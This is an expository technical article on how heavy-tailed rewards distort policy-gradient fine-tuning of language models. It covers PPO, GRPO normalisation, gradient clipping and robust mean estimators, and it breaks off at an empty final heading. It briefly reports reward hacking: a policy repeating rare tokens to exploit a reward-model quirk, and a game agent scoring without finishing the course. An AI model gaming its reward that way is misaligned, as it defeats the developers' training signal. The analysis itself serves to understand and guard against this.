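# Heavy-tailed rewards in policy-gradient fine-tuning of language models

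## How a reward becomes a policy update, and what a heavy tail is

Developers use reinforcement learning in the late stages of building a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scorer gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The standard algorithms are policy-gradient methods, in which each answer affects the parameter update in proportion to its reward. A reward signal is heavy-tailed when very large values are rare but still common enough to dominate sums and averages. When rewards are heavy-tailed, a handful of answers can determine the size and direction of an update computed from thousands.

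### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the original method. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and use them to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Finally, they train the instruction-following model to increase that number. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, researchers call its output a proxy reward. They call a better and usually more expensive score, used to evaluate the result, a "gold reward". Newer methods replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution.

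Each pass through the loop starts with a prompt x from a dataset. The model in training, called the policy, samples one or more answers, and π(y | x) denotes the probability it gives to answer y. The scorer grades the answers, and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, computes its own probability for the same text. The optimiser uses these numbers to update the policy's parameters, and the updated policy samples the next batch of answers. Lambert says a run takes thousands or even millions of batches. Because the policy generates its own training data, an answer that one large update made more probable will turn up more often in later batches.

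### From reward to gradient

Training aims to maximise J, the average reward over prompts and sampled answers. The parameters affect this average only by changing which answers appear, since the reward of any given answer is fixed. The derivation relies on the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. For one prompt it gives

∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

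The vector ∇ log π(y | x) has the name score function (it has nothing to do with the scorer's grade) and points in the direction that makes answer y more likely. In practice the algorithm averages over B sampled answers:

ĝ = (1/B) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

In the simplest version, the weight Aᵢ is the reward itself. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the policy gradient is then the gradient of ordinary supervised training on the sampled answers, with each answer weighted by its reward. If one answer gets a reward of 100 and the others in the batch get about 1, that answer has the same effect as if it appeared a hundred times in the training set.

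The gradient estimate is noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline b, a reference value for the prompt, from the reward. The difference is called the advantage. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the sampled answer, because probabilities sum to one and so E[b ∇ log π] = b ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0. With K answers to the same prompt, a common baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other K − 1. Since a baseline approximates the typical reward, subtracting it barely reduces an extreme one.

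Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a learned baseline, a second network that predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. It also reuses each batch for several gradient steps, typically one to four according to Lambert. After the first step the policy differs from the one that wrote the answers, and PPO corrects for this with the likelihood ratio ρ, the probability of a token (a word or word fragment) under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The algorithm maximises

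min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where clip forces ρ into the interval and ε is a small constant such as 0.2. The gradient vanishes once a token with positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely, or once a token with negative advantage has fallen below 1 − ε. This protects less against extreme rewards than it might seem to. On the first step after sampling ρ equals 1, the clip is inactive, and the advantage enters at full size. When the advantage is negative and ρ is above 1 + ε, the minimum selects the unclipped term ρA, which has no limit on the negative side.

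Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of G answers to one prompt and sets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

with the same advantage for every token of an answer, and it keeps PPO's clip. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. With the division in place, an outlier changes the weight of every other answer in its group, which the next section works out in numbers.

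Most recipes that use a reward model also add a KL penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy moves probability onto text that is unlikely under the reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract β times this divergence from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the loss. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models with checkable answers now omit the penalty.

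### What counts as a heavy tail

The literature uses three non-equivalent definitions of a heavy tail. The broadest is based on how fast the probability of large values falls. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a random variable X heavy-tailed if e^(st) P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every s > 0. This means the tail falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives nearly the same condition, that the moment generating function E[e^(sX)] is infinite for every s > 0. Normal and exponential variables are light-tailed by this test, and so is any variable with a finite range. All light-tailed variables on the positive numbers have finite moments of every order (the moment of order p is the average of X^p), but only some heavy-tailed ones do.

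The second definition is a power law, P(X > t) ≈ t^(−a), where a is the tail index. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) includes a slowly varying factor, such as a logarithm, which changes little here. Moments of order below a are finite. For a pure power law, moments of order a and above are infinite, so the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean when a is 1 or less.

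The third definition is the sub-Weibull family, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use for reward models:

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t/K)^θ), for all t ≥ 0.

Here K sets the scale and θ the thickness of the tail. With θ = 2 the tail is at most as heavy as a normal variable's, with θ = 1 it is at most as heavy as an exponential's, and values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. The condition is only an upper bound, so a variable that satisfies it with θ = 1/2 may have a much lighter tail than the bound allows. In the equivalent form that *Clip Body and Tail Separately* (2024) lists, the p-th root of the moment of order p grows no faster than a constant times p^(1/θ). All moments therefore exist for every θ, which excludes power laws from the family. The statistical literature does not always use this convention.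 Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), who proposed the family in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, write the reciprocal, so a larger θ means a heavier tail in their paper.

A heavy-tailed distribution can therefore have finite variance. The table compares six distributions, omitting minor factors from the normal and lognormal tails. The last column, calculated from the exact distributions, gives the level that one draw in a million exceeds, in standard deviations above the mean.

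| Law | P(X > t) | Heavy-tailed | Finite moments | One-in-a-million level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | e^(−t²/2) | no | all | 4.8 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | no | all | 12.8 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | e^(−√t) | yes | all | 42 |
| Lognormal | e^(−(ln t)²/2) | yes | all | 53 |
| Power law, a = 3 | t^(−3) | yes | orders below 3 | 114 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | t^(−1.5) | yes | orders below 1.5 | no standard deviation exists |

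Four of the six distributions are heavy-tailed, and only the last has infinite variance. The property that matters for a gradient average is common to all four: when a sum of independent draws is unusually large, the most likely cause is one enormous term. With light tails, the cause is more often several moderately large terms.

A language model's rewards cannot literally follow any of these heavy-tailed laws. Answers have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many possible answers, the reward has a maximum, and every moment is finite. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed law models it well over the values it can take. From here on, "heavy-tailed" has that meaning, and "infinite variance" means a variance that the rarest answers dominate.

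The range that matters depends on how many answers a run samples, and over a limited range the laws can be hard to tell apart, or the lighter tail can even look heavier. With the table's formulas, the Weibull tail e^(−√t) exceeds the power law t^(−3) from t ≈ 1.5 to t ≈ 290. The power law is heavier in the limit, but it overtakes the Weibull only at a level that about one draw in 24 million exceeds. The tail also depends on both the scorer and the distribution of answers. A reward model can show no extreme values on what the starting policy normally writes and still give them to strings that this policy almost never produces, and training changes which strings are rare.

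### Reward, advantage, likelihood ratio and gradient

Papers call several different quantities in the update "heavy-tailed." Zhang and colleagues, for example, list reward-model scores and gradient noise as separate cases. A result about one quantity often does not hold for another.

The reward is the number the scorer returns. To compute the advantage, the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward and sometimes divides the result by a measure of spread. Subtracting a constant leaves the tail as heavy as before. GRPO's division by the spread, however, caps the advantage at a value that depends only on the group size, no matter how heavy the tail of the rewards is.

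The likelihood ratio becomes extreme when the current policy gives a token much more probability than the sampling policy did, either because earlier steps on the same batch changed the policy or because the sampling and training software hold slightly different versions of the model. Lambert notes that one token with a large ratio can dominate an update for long answers, and for large models that activate only part of their network on each token. This can happen even when every reward is 0 or 1, because the ratio does not depend on the reward. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, and *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) shows that products of variables with normal-like tails can be heavy-tailed. For example, the cube of a normal variable has θ = 2/3.

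Each token's contribution to the gradient is the product of its advantage, its likelihood ratio and its score function. An extreme gradient can come from any one of these factors, or from several moderately large ones that coincide. Heavy-tailed gradients are therefore weak evidence of heavy-tailed rewards, and bounding the reward may still leave the gradient heavy-tailed.

### Where extreme rewards come from

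Among the sources of heavy-tailed rewards, theorists discuss errors in the reward model most. The usual training method only loosely constrains the scale of the model's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of pairwise choice, the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so only differences between scores matter. The training loss for a pair in which the preferred answer leads by Δ is log(1 + e^(−Δ)). At Δ = 5 the model already gives the human choice a probability of 99.3%, and the loss is 0.007; widening the gap to 50 would lower the loss by less than 0.007. Once the model ranks a pair correctly, the loss does not require a very large score and does little to prevent one. Kwa and colleagues observe that some error is inevitable because preference data are limited and the people who supply them have biases.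 Text unlike the training data adds to the error. Lambert gives the example that reward models can assign unpredictable scores to answers cut off at a length limit.

An error in the reward does more harm when the policy can exploit it reliably. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model raises their score. Kwa and colleagues cite an older case outside language, in which an agent earned a high score in a racing video game without completing the course. A single sample that exploits an error by chance is enough to start the policy learning to exploit it, because a policy-gradient step makes the sampled answer more probable in proportion to its reward.

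Some extreme rewards are correct. If the task measure has no upper limit, a few outcomes may really be worth far more than the rest. Kwa and colleagues mention trading profit, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, and warn that an agent whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. A reward equal to a program's speedup factor also has no fixed upper limit, and a real algorithmic improvement and a fault in the timing code could produce the same number. Rare successes raise a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. On the hardest prompts, only a few sampled answers may be correct, and Lambert describes these as a strong training signal. An outlier's value is not enough to tell whether it is an error or a real success, so any method that automatically shrinks outliers will shrink both.

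Pass/fail rewards remove part of the problem. A checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise produces light-tailed rewards by every definition above, and when it wrongly accepts an answer, the error is at most 1. The update can still be uneven because dividing by a small group spread magnifies the effect of a lone success, likelihood ratios can be extreme, and a KL penalty folded into the reward introduces log(π / π_ref), which has no fixed upper limit. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no built-in bound, so how heavy their tails are has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues note that commonly used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

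## Calculation: what one extreme reward does to a single update

A training step estimates the exact gradient ∇J with an average over a finite batch of n answers, ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ Aᵢsᵢ, where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and sᵢ is its score function. One extreme reward affects the step by changing this average.

### The variance of the gradient estimate

Assume for now that the answers are independent draws and that the baseline does not depend on the batch. Every term Aᵢsᵢ then has mean ∇J, and the squared error of the average expands to

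‖ĝ − ∇J‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ (Aᵢsᵢ − ∇J) · (Aₖsₖ − ∇J).

When i and k differ, the two factors are independent with mean zero, so their expected product is zero. The n terms with i = k remain, and each has expectation E[A²‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖². Hence

E‖ĝ − ∇J‖² = (1/n) ( E[A²‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖² ).

A rare answer can still contribute heavily to E[A²‖s‖²] because the advantage A is squared. Suppose an answer turns up once in 10,000 draws and has an advantage of 100. If the score functions s have similar lengths, this answer adds about as much to the expectation as all the ordinary answers with advantages around 1 combined.

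The expectation could be infinite because of the advantage or the score function, but for a language model the score function is the less likely cause. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. In the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits, the sampled token's entry is one minus its probability, and every other token's entry is minus its own probability. The length of this vector is at most √2, and for a rare sampled token it is close to 1 or greater. The score function therefore neither becomes very large on rare tokens nor shrinks enough to offset a huge reward. The variance is then infinite when the second moment of the reward is infinite, which for a power law means a tail index of 2 or less.

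An older experiment fits this algebra. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) trained PPO on eight simulated control tasks and examined the first gradient step on each batch, where the likelihood ratio is 1. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on, but with the advantage divided out, they stayed light-tailed throughout. None of the policies was a language model, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

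### Why a baseline does not remove the tail

Subtracting a baseline b replaces the reward R by R − b. Since R² ≤ 2(R − b)² + 2b² for any two numbers,

E[(R − b)²‖s‖²] ≥ ½ E[R²‖s‖²] − b² E‖s‖².

If the first term on the right is infinite, the left side is infinite for every finite b. When the variance is finite, the best constant baseline is b* = E[R‖s‖²] / E‖s‖², and it lowers the second moment by (b*)² E‖s‖².

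A baseline can remove extreme rewards that it predicts. If some prompts earn high rewards whatever the model writes, a baseline that depends on the prompt subtracts the difference between prompts. PPO's value network also takes the partial answer as input. Once the text makes a huge reward predictable, a well-trained network leaves only small advantages for the remaining tokens, but the advantage of the token that made the reward predictable still includes the whole jump in predicted reward.

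A baseline computed from the batch can spread an outlier's effect to other answers. With K answers to one prompt, the leave-one-out average includes the outlier's reward in the baselines of the other K − 1. A reward of 100 among eight answers lowers the advantage of each of the other seven by about 14. Lambert notes that the estimator stays unbiased because no answer's own reward enters its baseline. The shift therefore averages out over many batches, but it fully affects the update where the outlier occurs.

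### How slowly the error falls when the variance is infinite

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the typical error of an average shrinks more slowly than the usual 1/√n because of the size of the largest draw. If P(X > t) = t^(−a), the expected number of draws above t among n draws is n·t^(−a). This number equals 1 at t = n^(1/a), so the largest draw is typically on the order of n^(1/a).

The smaller draws add an error of the same order. Up to a constant, the sum of the draws below t has variance n·t^(2−a). At t = n^(1/a) this is n^(2/a), which corresponds to a standard deviation of n^(1/a). The whole sum therefore misses its expected value by roughly n^(1/a), and dividing by n gives

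typical error ≈ constant × n^(−(1 − 1/a)).

At a = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3, so halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as many answers, compared with 4 times when the variance is finite. At a = 1.2 it takes 64 times as many, and at a = 1.1 about 2,000 times.

Larger batches also don't dilute the effect of the answer with the most extreme reward. A language model has so many parameters that the score functions of unrelated answers may be nearly perpendicular. If they are, the squared length of ĝ is close to (1/n²) Σᵢ Aᵢ²‖sᵢ‖². For rewards with a = 1.5 and score functions of equal length, this sum averages four times its largest term, however large the batch grows (the general factor is 2/(2 − a)). One answer therefore supplies, on average, at least a quarter of the squared length. If the rewards had finite variance, that share would fall towards zero as n increases.

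Real rewards have a maximum, so the ordinary rate eventually replaces the slow one as the number of answers grows. If the maximum is M times the scale of a typical reward, this happens at around M^a answers. For a = 1.5 and M = 10,000, that is a million answers, so an update computed from a few thousand is well within the slow range. *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) defines heavy-tailed rewards as those with a finite moment of some order above 1 and at most 2, which covers this case. Theorists have derived learning guarantees under this condition.

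### A finite-variance example with 512 answers

Even when rewards have finite variance, estimates from ordinary batch sizes can be very noisy. Suppose a scorer returns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns noise around 0 with variance 1. The mean reward is 1 and the second moment is about 1,001. If all score functions have length 1 and the reward is independent of their direction, the best constant baseline is 1, and subtracting it lowers the second moment only from about 1,001 to 1,000. The reward's standard deviation is about 32, so for a batch of 512 answers the standard error of the mean is 32/√512, or about 1.4, which is larger than the mean itself.

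The distribution of batch means is lumpy:

| Extreme rewards in the batch | Probability | Mean reward of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | about 0 |
| 1 | 31% | about 1.95 |
| 2 | 8% | about 3.9 |
| 3 or more | 1.5% | about 5.9 or more |

Ordinary noise spreads the batch means around each of these values by only 0.04, so almost no batch has a mean near the true value of 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 100,000 answers, compared with 100 without the extreme reward.

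The same imbalance appears in the gradient. If every score function has length 1, the answer with the extreme reward in a batch with one such reward contributes a vector of length 1,000/512 ≈ 1.95. If the other 511 contributions point in unrelated directions, their sum has length √511/512 ≈ 0.044, about 1/44 as long. Even if all 511 pointed the same way, their sum would have length about 0.8 for normally distributed noise.

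The effect of such a step on probabilities can be calculated for a very simple policy in which every possible answer has its own logit. Suppose the policy is trained by plain gradient ascent, with a step size at which a reward of 1 raises the sampled answer's logit by 0.01. An ordinary answer with a reward of 1 then becomes about 1% more likely. Suppose also that the answer with the extreme reward has a probability of 0.001 and that every other answer is individually rare. The extreme answer's logit rises by about 10, which multiplies its odds by roughly 22,000. Its probability jumps from 0.001 to about 0.96 in one step, so nearly every answer in the next batch is a copy of it. Practical optimisers take smaller and more controlled steps, but the extreme reward still dominates the gradient they start from.

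A larger batch helps only if the reward is correct. If the answer really is worth 1,000, the true gradient includes its contribution, and the 60% of batches without it miss most of what the model should learn. If the reward is a scorer's mistake, ∇J points towards the wrongly scored answer, and more samples only estimate that wrong direction more precisely.

### Group normalisation bounds the outlier and erases the rest

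GRPO computes an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight answers to one prompt have rewards 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, the mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation, with the group size G in the denominator, is 0.229. The 0.7 answer has an advantage of +1.09 and the 0.1 answer has −1.53, a gap of 2.62.

If the reward of 0.8 is replaced by 100, the mean rises to 12.85 and the standard deviation to 32.9. The outlier's advantage is +2.65, while the 0.7 answer falls to −0.37 and the 0.1 answer rises to −0.39. The gap between these two shrinks from 2.62 to 0.018, so the update now weights a good answer and a poor one almost equally. The answers with rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which were above average before, now have negative advantages. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) calls such a reversal an "advantage sign flip" and reports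 that it is most common in groups of two or four, where the mean is noisy even without an extreme reward.

The numbers +2.65 and −0.37 are close to limits that depend only on the group size. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, derive them by adding a shift Δ to one reward rⱼ in a group with mean r̄ and standard deviation s_R. The mean moves by Δ/G, and the new variance is

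s_Δ² = s_R² + 2Δ(rⱼ − r̄)/G + (G − 1)Δ²/G².

For large |Δ| the last term dominates, so s_Δ ≈ |Δ|√(G − 1)/G. The shifted reward now lies about Δ(G − 1)/G from the new mean, and every other reward lies about −Δ/G from it. Dividing by s_Δ gives, for a positive shift,

outlier: Aⱼ → √(G − 1),  every other answer: Aᵢ → −1/√(G − 1).

For a negative shift both signs reverse. The difference between two untouched answers is exactly (rᵢ − rₖ)/s_Δ, which tends to zero.

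The first limit also caps the size of every advantage, whatever the group's rewards. Group-normalised advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most G. If one advantage is M, the other G − 1 sum to −M, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares sum to at least M²/(G − 1). So M² + M²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |M| ≤ √(G − 1). This cap is 2.65 for eight answers, 3.87 for sixteen and 7.94 for sixty-four. It is slightly lower in software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator, at 2.47 for eight answers.

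Inserting the limits into the gradient shows what remains of the group's information. On the first step after sampling, the group's contribution becomes

(√(G − 1)/G) × (sⱼ − average of the other score functions).

In the limit, the advantages distinguish the outlier from the other seven answers but no longer distinguish those seven from each other. A pass/fail group with one correct answer has exactly these advantages, but there normalisation erases no differences among the failures, because they all had the same reward.

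A much smaller outlier can still halve the gaps among the other answers. If the shifted answer started at the group mean, the formula gives s_Δ/s_R = √(1 + (G − 1)δ²/G²), where δ is the shift in units of the original standard deviation. The gaps halve when this ratio reaches 2, at δ ≈ 5.2 for a group of eight and δ ≈ 7.2 for a group of sixteen.

Li and colleagues checked the effect on saved rewards, with no further training. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers that a reward model had scored, and shifted one reward at a time. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.165 across the dataset but typically only 0.165 within a group, so four dataset standard deviations equaled about 28 within-group ones. A reward that looks only moderately unusual across the dataset can therefore be extreme within its group. Shifting a reward by four dataset standard deviations left 14.5% of the original contrast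 among the other 15 answers, and shifting it by 16 left 3.6%. The formula above predicts 14.5% and 3.7%.

Normalisation also discards the size of the outlier. A reward of 100 and a reward of a million both receive an advantage of about +2.65, which limits the damage if the reward is an error but wastes information if it reflects a real success. A larger outlier can also make a smaller one's advantage negative. In a group with rewards from 0.1 to 0.6 plus 100 and 1,000, the answer worth 100 has an advantage of −0.12, so the update discourages it even though it scored more than a hundred times as much as any of the six ordinary answers.

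### The same group without division

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. With the reward of 100 in the group, the outlier's advantage is +87.15, the 0.7 answer's is −12.15 and the 0.1 answer's is −12.75. The gap between the two ordinary answers is 0.60, the same as before the outlier was added. This is a smaller improvement than it appears, because dividing all eight advantages by the same number does not change their proportions. The ordinary gap is 0.7% of the outlier's advantage with or without division, so the group's gradient points in the same direction and differs only in length.

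The length of a group's gradient matters once the algorithm averages over several prompts. Suppose a batch has 64 groups of eight answers, 63 with rewards from 0.1 to 0.8 and one with the outlier, and the score functions are perpendicular and equally long. If the rewards are only centred, the group with the outlier supplies 99.7% of the squared length of the batch gradient. If they are also divided by their group's standard deviation, each group supplies 1/64, or 1.6%, which confines the harm to one prompt.

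The value of this trade-off depends on how often extreme rewards occur. If one answer in 1,000 has an extreme reward, about 0.8% of groups of eight contain one, and the lost comparisons hardly matter. At one answer in 20, about a third of groups lose these comparisons. Even with normalisation, the policy can still learn a scoring error over many updates, because a wrongly scored answer with an extreme reward receives close to the largest possible advantage when it is the only one in its group. Its advantage falls as such answers become more common. If their rewards are equal and very large, two such answers in a group of eight get +1.73 each, and four get +1 each.

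### Why a robust centre alone does not help

The flipped signs suggest replacing the mean with a centre that one reward cannot move far, such as the median. In the example, the median remains 0.45 after the outlier arrives, and the 0.7 answer keeps a positive advantage. That leaves the choice of divisor. Li and colleagues prove that no common divisor preserves both the outlier's weight and the contrast among the other answers.

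Suppose each advantage is the difference rᵢ − m divided by a common scale d, and the centre m stays bounded while one reward grows by Δ. The outlier's difference is then Δ plus a bounded amount, and all other differences stay bounded. If d also stays bounded, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. Keeping that advantage bounded requires d to grow at least in proportion to |Δ|, which sends every other advantage to zero. When d is the root-mean-square distance from m, the outlier's advantage tends to √G, slightly above GRPO's limit of √(G − 1).

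The table applies this to the eight answers. The last row uses Kim's scale, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Kim works with odd-sized groups, where one answer falls exactly on the median. This group has an even number of answers, so each median is the midpoint of the two central values.

| Centre and divisor | Eighth reward | 0.1 answer | 0.7 answer | Eighth answer | Gap, 0.1 to 0.7 |
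|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation | 0.8 | −1.53 | +1.09 | +1.53 | 2.62 |
| Mean, standard deviation | 100 | −0.39 | −0.37 | +2.65 | 0.018 |
| Mean, no division | 100 | −12.75 | −12.15 | +87.15 | 0.60 |
| Median, root mean square | 100 | −0.010 | +0.007 | +2.83 | 0.017 |
| Median, MAD | 100 | −1.75 | +1.25 | +498 | 3.00 |

With the root-mean-square scale, subtracting the median restores the correct signs, but the advantages are too small to matter. With the MAD, the ordinary answers have exactly the advantages they would have without the outlier, but the outlier has an advantage of 498. Combining the median and the MAD is therefore safe only when something else limits the rewards. With pass/fail rewards, the MAD is also zero whenever more than half the group has the same reward. The size of the nonzero advantages then depends on the small constant that Kim adds to the denominator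 to avoid division by zero.

The results from Li and colleagues' saved groups are consistent with the proof. At the largest shift, a robust centre moved by only 0.06 overall standard deviations, while the ordinary mean moved by 1. Even so, the contrast among the untouched answers fell to 3.5% of its original value, almost the same as the 3.6% under standard normalisation. Avoiding the dilemma requires a function that compresses large differences before the algorithm computes the scale. In the same test, one such function kept 52% of the contrast.

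### Clipping the gradient of the whole batch

Many training programs limit the length of the batch gradient. If ‖ĝ‖ exceeds a threshold c, they replace ĝ by c·ĝ/‖ĝ‖. This scales every component equally, so it shortens the step without changing its direction.

In the batch of 512 with one reward of 1,000, the outlier contributed a vector of length 1.95, and the other answers together contributed one of length 0.044. If the clipping threshold c is 0.05, just above the length of an ordinary batch gradient, clipping shrinks both parts by a factor of about 39, to lengths of about 0.05 and 0.001. The clipped gradient has a normal length, but its direction is almost entirely the outlier's, and the other 511 answers have almost no effect on the update.

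Clipping still reduces the outliers' influence over a whole run. In the example, the extreme answers exert an average pull of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 per update without clipping. With clipping, 40% of batches contain an outlier and each of those contributes at most 0.05, so the average pull is at most about 0.02. The batches without an outlier keep their full ordinary signal. Dividing the 512 answers into eight parts and taking a separate clipped step on each also helps, because one outlier then spoils only one of the eight steps.

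Limiting each answer's contribution before averaging avoids the change of direction. With a cap of 5 on the advantage, the outlier contributes 5/512 ≈ 0.01, less than a quarter of what the ordinary answers contribute. However, the cap biases the update, because it reduces the average contribution of extreme answers from 1 to 0.005 even if their rewards are correct. Batch clipping is biased for the same reason, though in this example it leaves their average contribution four times as large as the cap does.

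The optimiser Adam, which most language-model training uses in some form, limits updates differently. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If one batch produces a gradient 44 times the usual size in every parameter, the first step is about 2.6 times the learning rate with the common decay constants of 0.9 and 0.999. The gradient average then carries the outlier's direction into the following steps, for a total movement of roughly 26 times the learning rate. The outlier also raises the squared average, which initially makes later steps about 40% smaller, though this effect fades over a few thousand updates. Clipping the batch gradient before it reaches Adam avoids most of this, but the clipped step still follows the outlier's direction.

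### Large negative rewards

The variance formula contains A², so a reward of −1,000 adds as much noise as a reward of +1,000. The group limits also hold with their signs reversed. If the 0.1 reward in the group of eight is replaced by −100, that answer's advantage becomes −2.65. The 0.2 answer's advantage rises from −1.09 to +0.37, and the 0.8 answer's becomes +0.39. One extremely low reward therefore makes the update reinforce the other seven answers almost equally, including the poor ones.

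Positive and negative outliers affect the policy less symmetrically. In the simple policy with one logit per answer, a reward of +1,000 raised an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.96. A reward of −1,000 lowers it from 0.001 to about 0.00000005, and the other answers share the freed 0.1%. The rare answer had little probability to lose, and the policy will hardly ever sample it again. After a positive outlier, most of the next batch consists of that same answer. Negative outliers are a greater concern in real networks because answers share parameters, so a large step away from one bad answer also changes the probabilities of every answer that resembles it.

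Over repeated steps on the same batch, updates that raise a token's probability also weaken as it approaches 1, because the score function shrinks towards zero. Updates that lower the probability don't fade in this way. As it approaches 0, the score function with respect to the logits keeps a length of at least about 1, and the log-probability has no lower limit. For a negative advantage, PPO's clip removes this push once the likelihood ratio falls below 1 − ε, but it doesn't limit high ratios. The −100 answer has an advantage of −88 under plain mean-centring, so a likelihood ratio of 3 gives a token in it a weight of −264. Under GRPO's normalisation, the weight is −7.9.

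Extreme negative advantages can also arise without extreme rewards. In the control tasks of Garg and colleagues, negative advantages became increasingly heavy-tailed during training, while positive ones stayed light-tailed and returns became only slightly heavier-tailed. The researchers attribute this pattern to the learned value network, which PPO uses as a baseline to reduce noise. The network overestimated the value of actions that turned out badly.

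## Convergence theory: learning when the variance is infinite

A training run makes thousands of updates, so noise in any one update matters less if the errors average out. Theorists have studied when this happens for rewards or gradients with a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2. For a power law with tail index a, the moment of order p is finite for any p below a.

### Estimating a mean from heavy-tailed samples

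No estimator improves much on the ordinary average's slow n^(−(1−1/a)) rate. The average's real weakness is that it occasionally misses by a very large amount. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, collect estimators μ̂ that avoid this. With probability at least 1 − δ, these estimators satisfy

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ v^(1/p) · ( C log(1/δ) / n )^((p−1)/p),

where v bounds the moment of order p and C is a constant that depends on the estimator. At p = 2 the bound has the familiar 1/√n form. For the ordinary average, the corresponding bound grows with (1/δ)^(1/p) instead of a power of the logarithm. At p = 1.5, tightening the permitted failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the average's error bound by about 22 and the robust estimators' bound by about 1.26.

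The simplest robust estimator is the truncated mean, which sets every draw whose magnitude exceeds a threshold B to zero and then averages. Its bias is at most E|X|^p / B^(p−1), because |X| ≤ |X|^p / B^(p−1) whenever |X| exceeds B. A higher threshold reduces the bias but adds noise, so Bubeck and colleagues raise the threshold for the t-th draw in proportion to t^(1/p). Because the truncation is centred on zero, adding 100 to every reward changes which rewards the estimator sets to zero and weakens the guarantee.

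The median of means avoids that problem. It splits the draws into k blocks, averages each block and returns the median of the k averages. Each block average is far from μ with probability at most 1/4, and the median is far off only if at least half the block averages are, which has probability at most e^(−k/8). The estimate is biased for skewed distributions, because if most blocks contain no extreme reward, the median reflects only those blocks.

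Catoni's estimator shrinks large deviations gradually. It solves Σᵢ ψ(s(Xᵢ − m)) = 0 for m, where ψ(x) is close to x near zero and grows only logarithmically for large |x|, and s sets where this flattening begins. If ψ(x) were equal to x everywhere, m would be the ordinary average. When the tail is one-sided, the flattening pulls the estimate towards the bulk of the data. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (2020) restates the estimator's guarantee for finite variance, while the guarantees for the truncated mean and the median of means need only a finite moment of order p.

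These guarantees can be too loose to help at ordinary batch sizes. An example is the earlier scorer, which returns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise noise around 0, with 512 answers, p = 2 and δ = 0.01. The truncation threshold never rises above about 334, so the truncated mean discards every reward of 1,000. The median of means uses 37 blocks of 13 answers, and nearly all of them contain no extreme reward. Both estimators return about 0, although the true mean is 1. That error is within the guaranteed bounds, which are about 12 for the truncated mean and 42 for the median of means.

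A gradient is a vector, and the median of a set of vectors has no single definition. *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (2024) reviews several extensions, including a "tournament" version of the median of means by Lugosi and Mendelson. For independent draws with covariance matrix Σ, its error is of order

√(Tr Σ / n) + √(‖Σ‖ log(1/δ) / n).

The first term contains the total variance over all directions, and the second contains only the variance in the noisiest direction. Garg and colleagues tried a more practical extension, the geometric median of block means, in a variant of PPO.

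### Regret with heavy-tailed rewards

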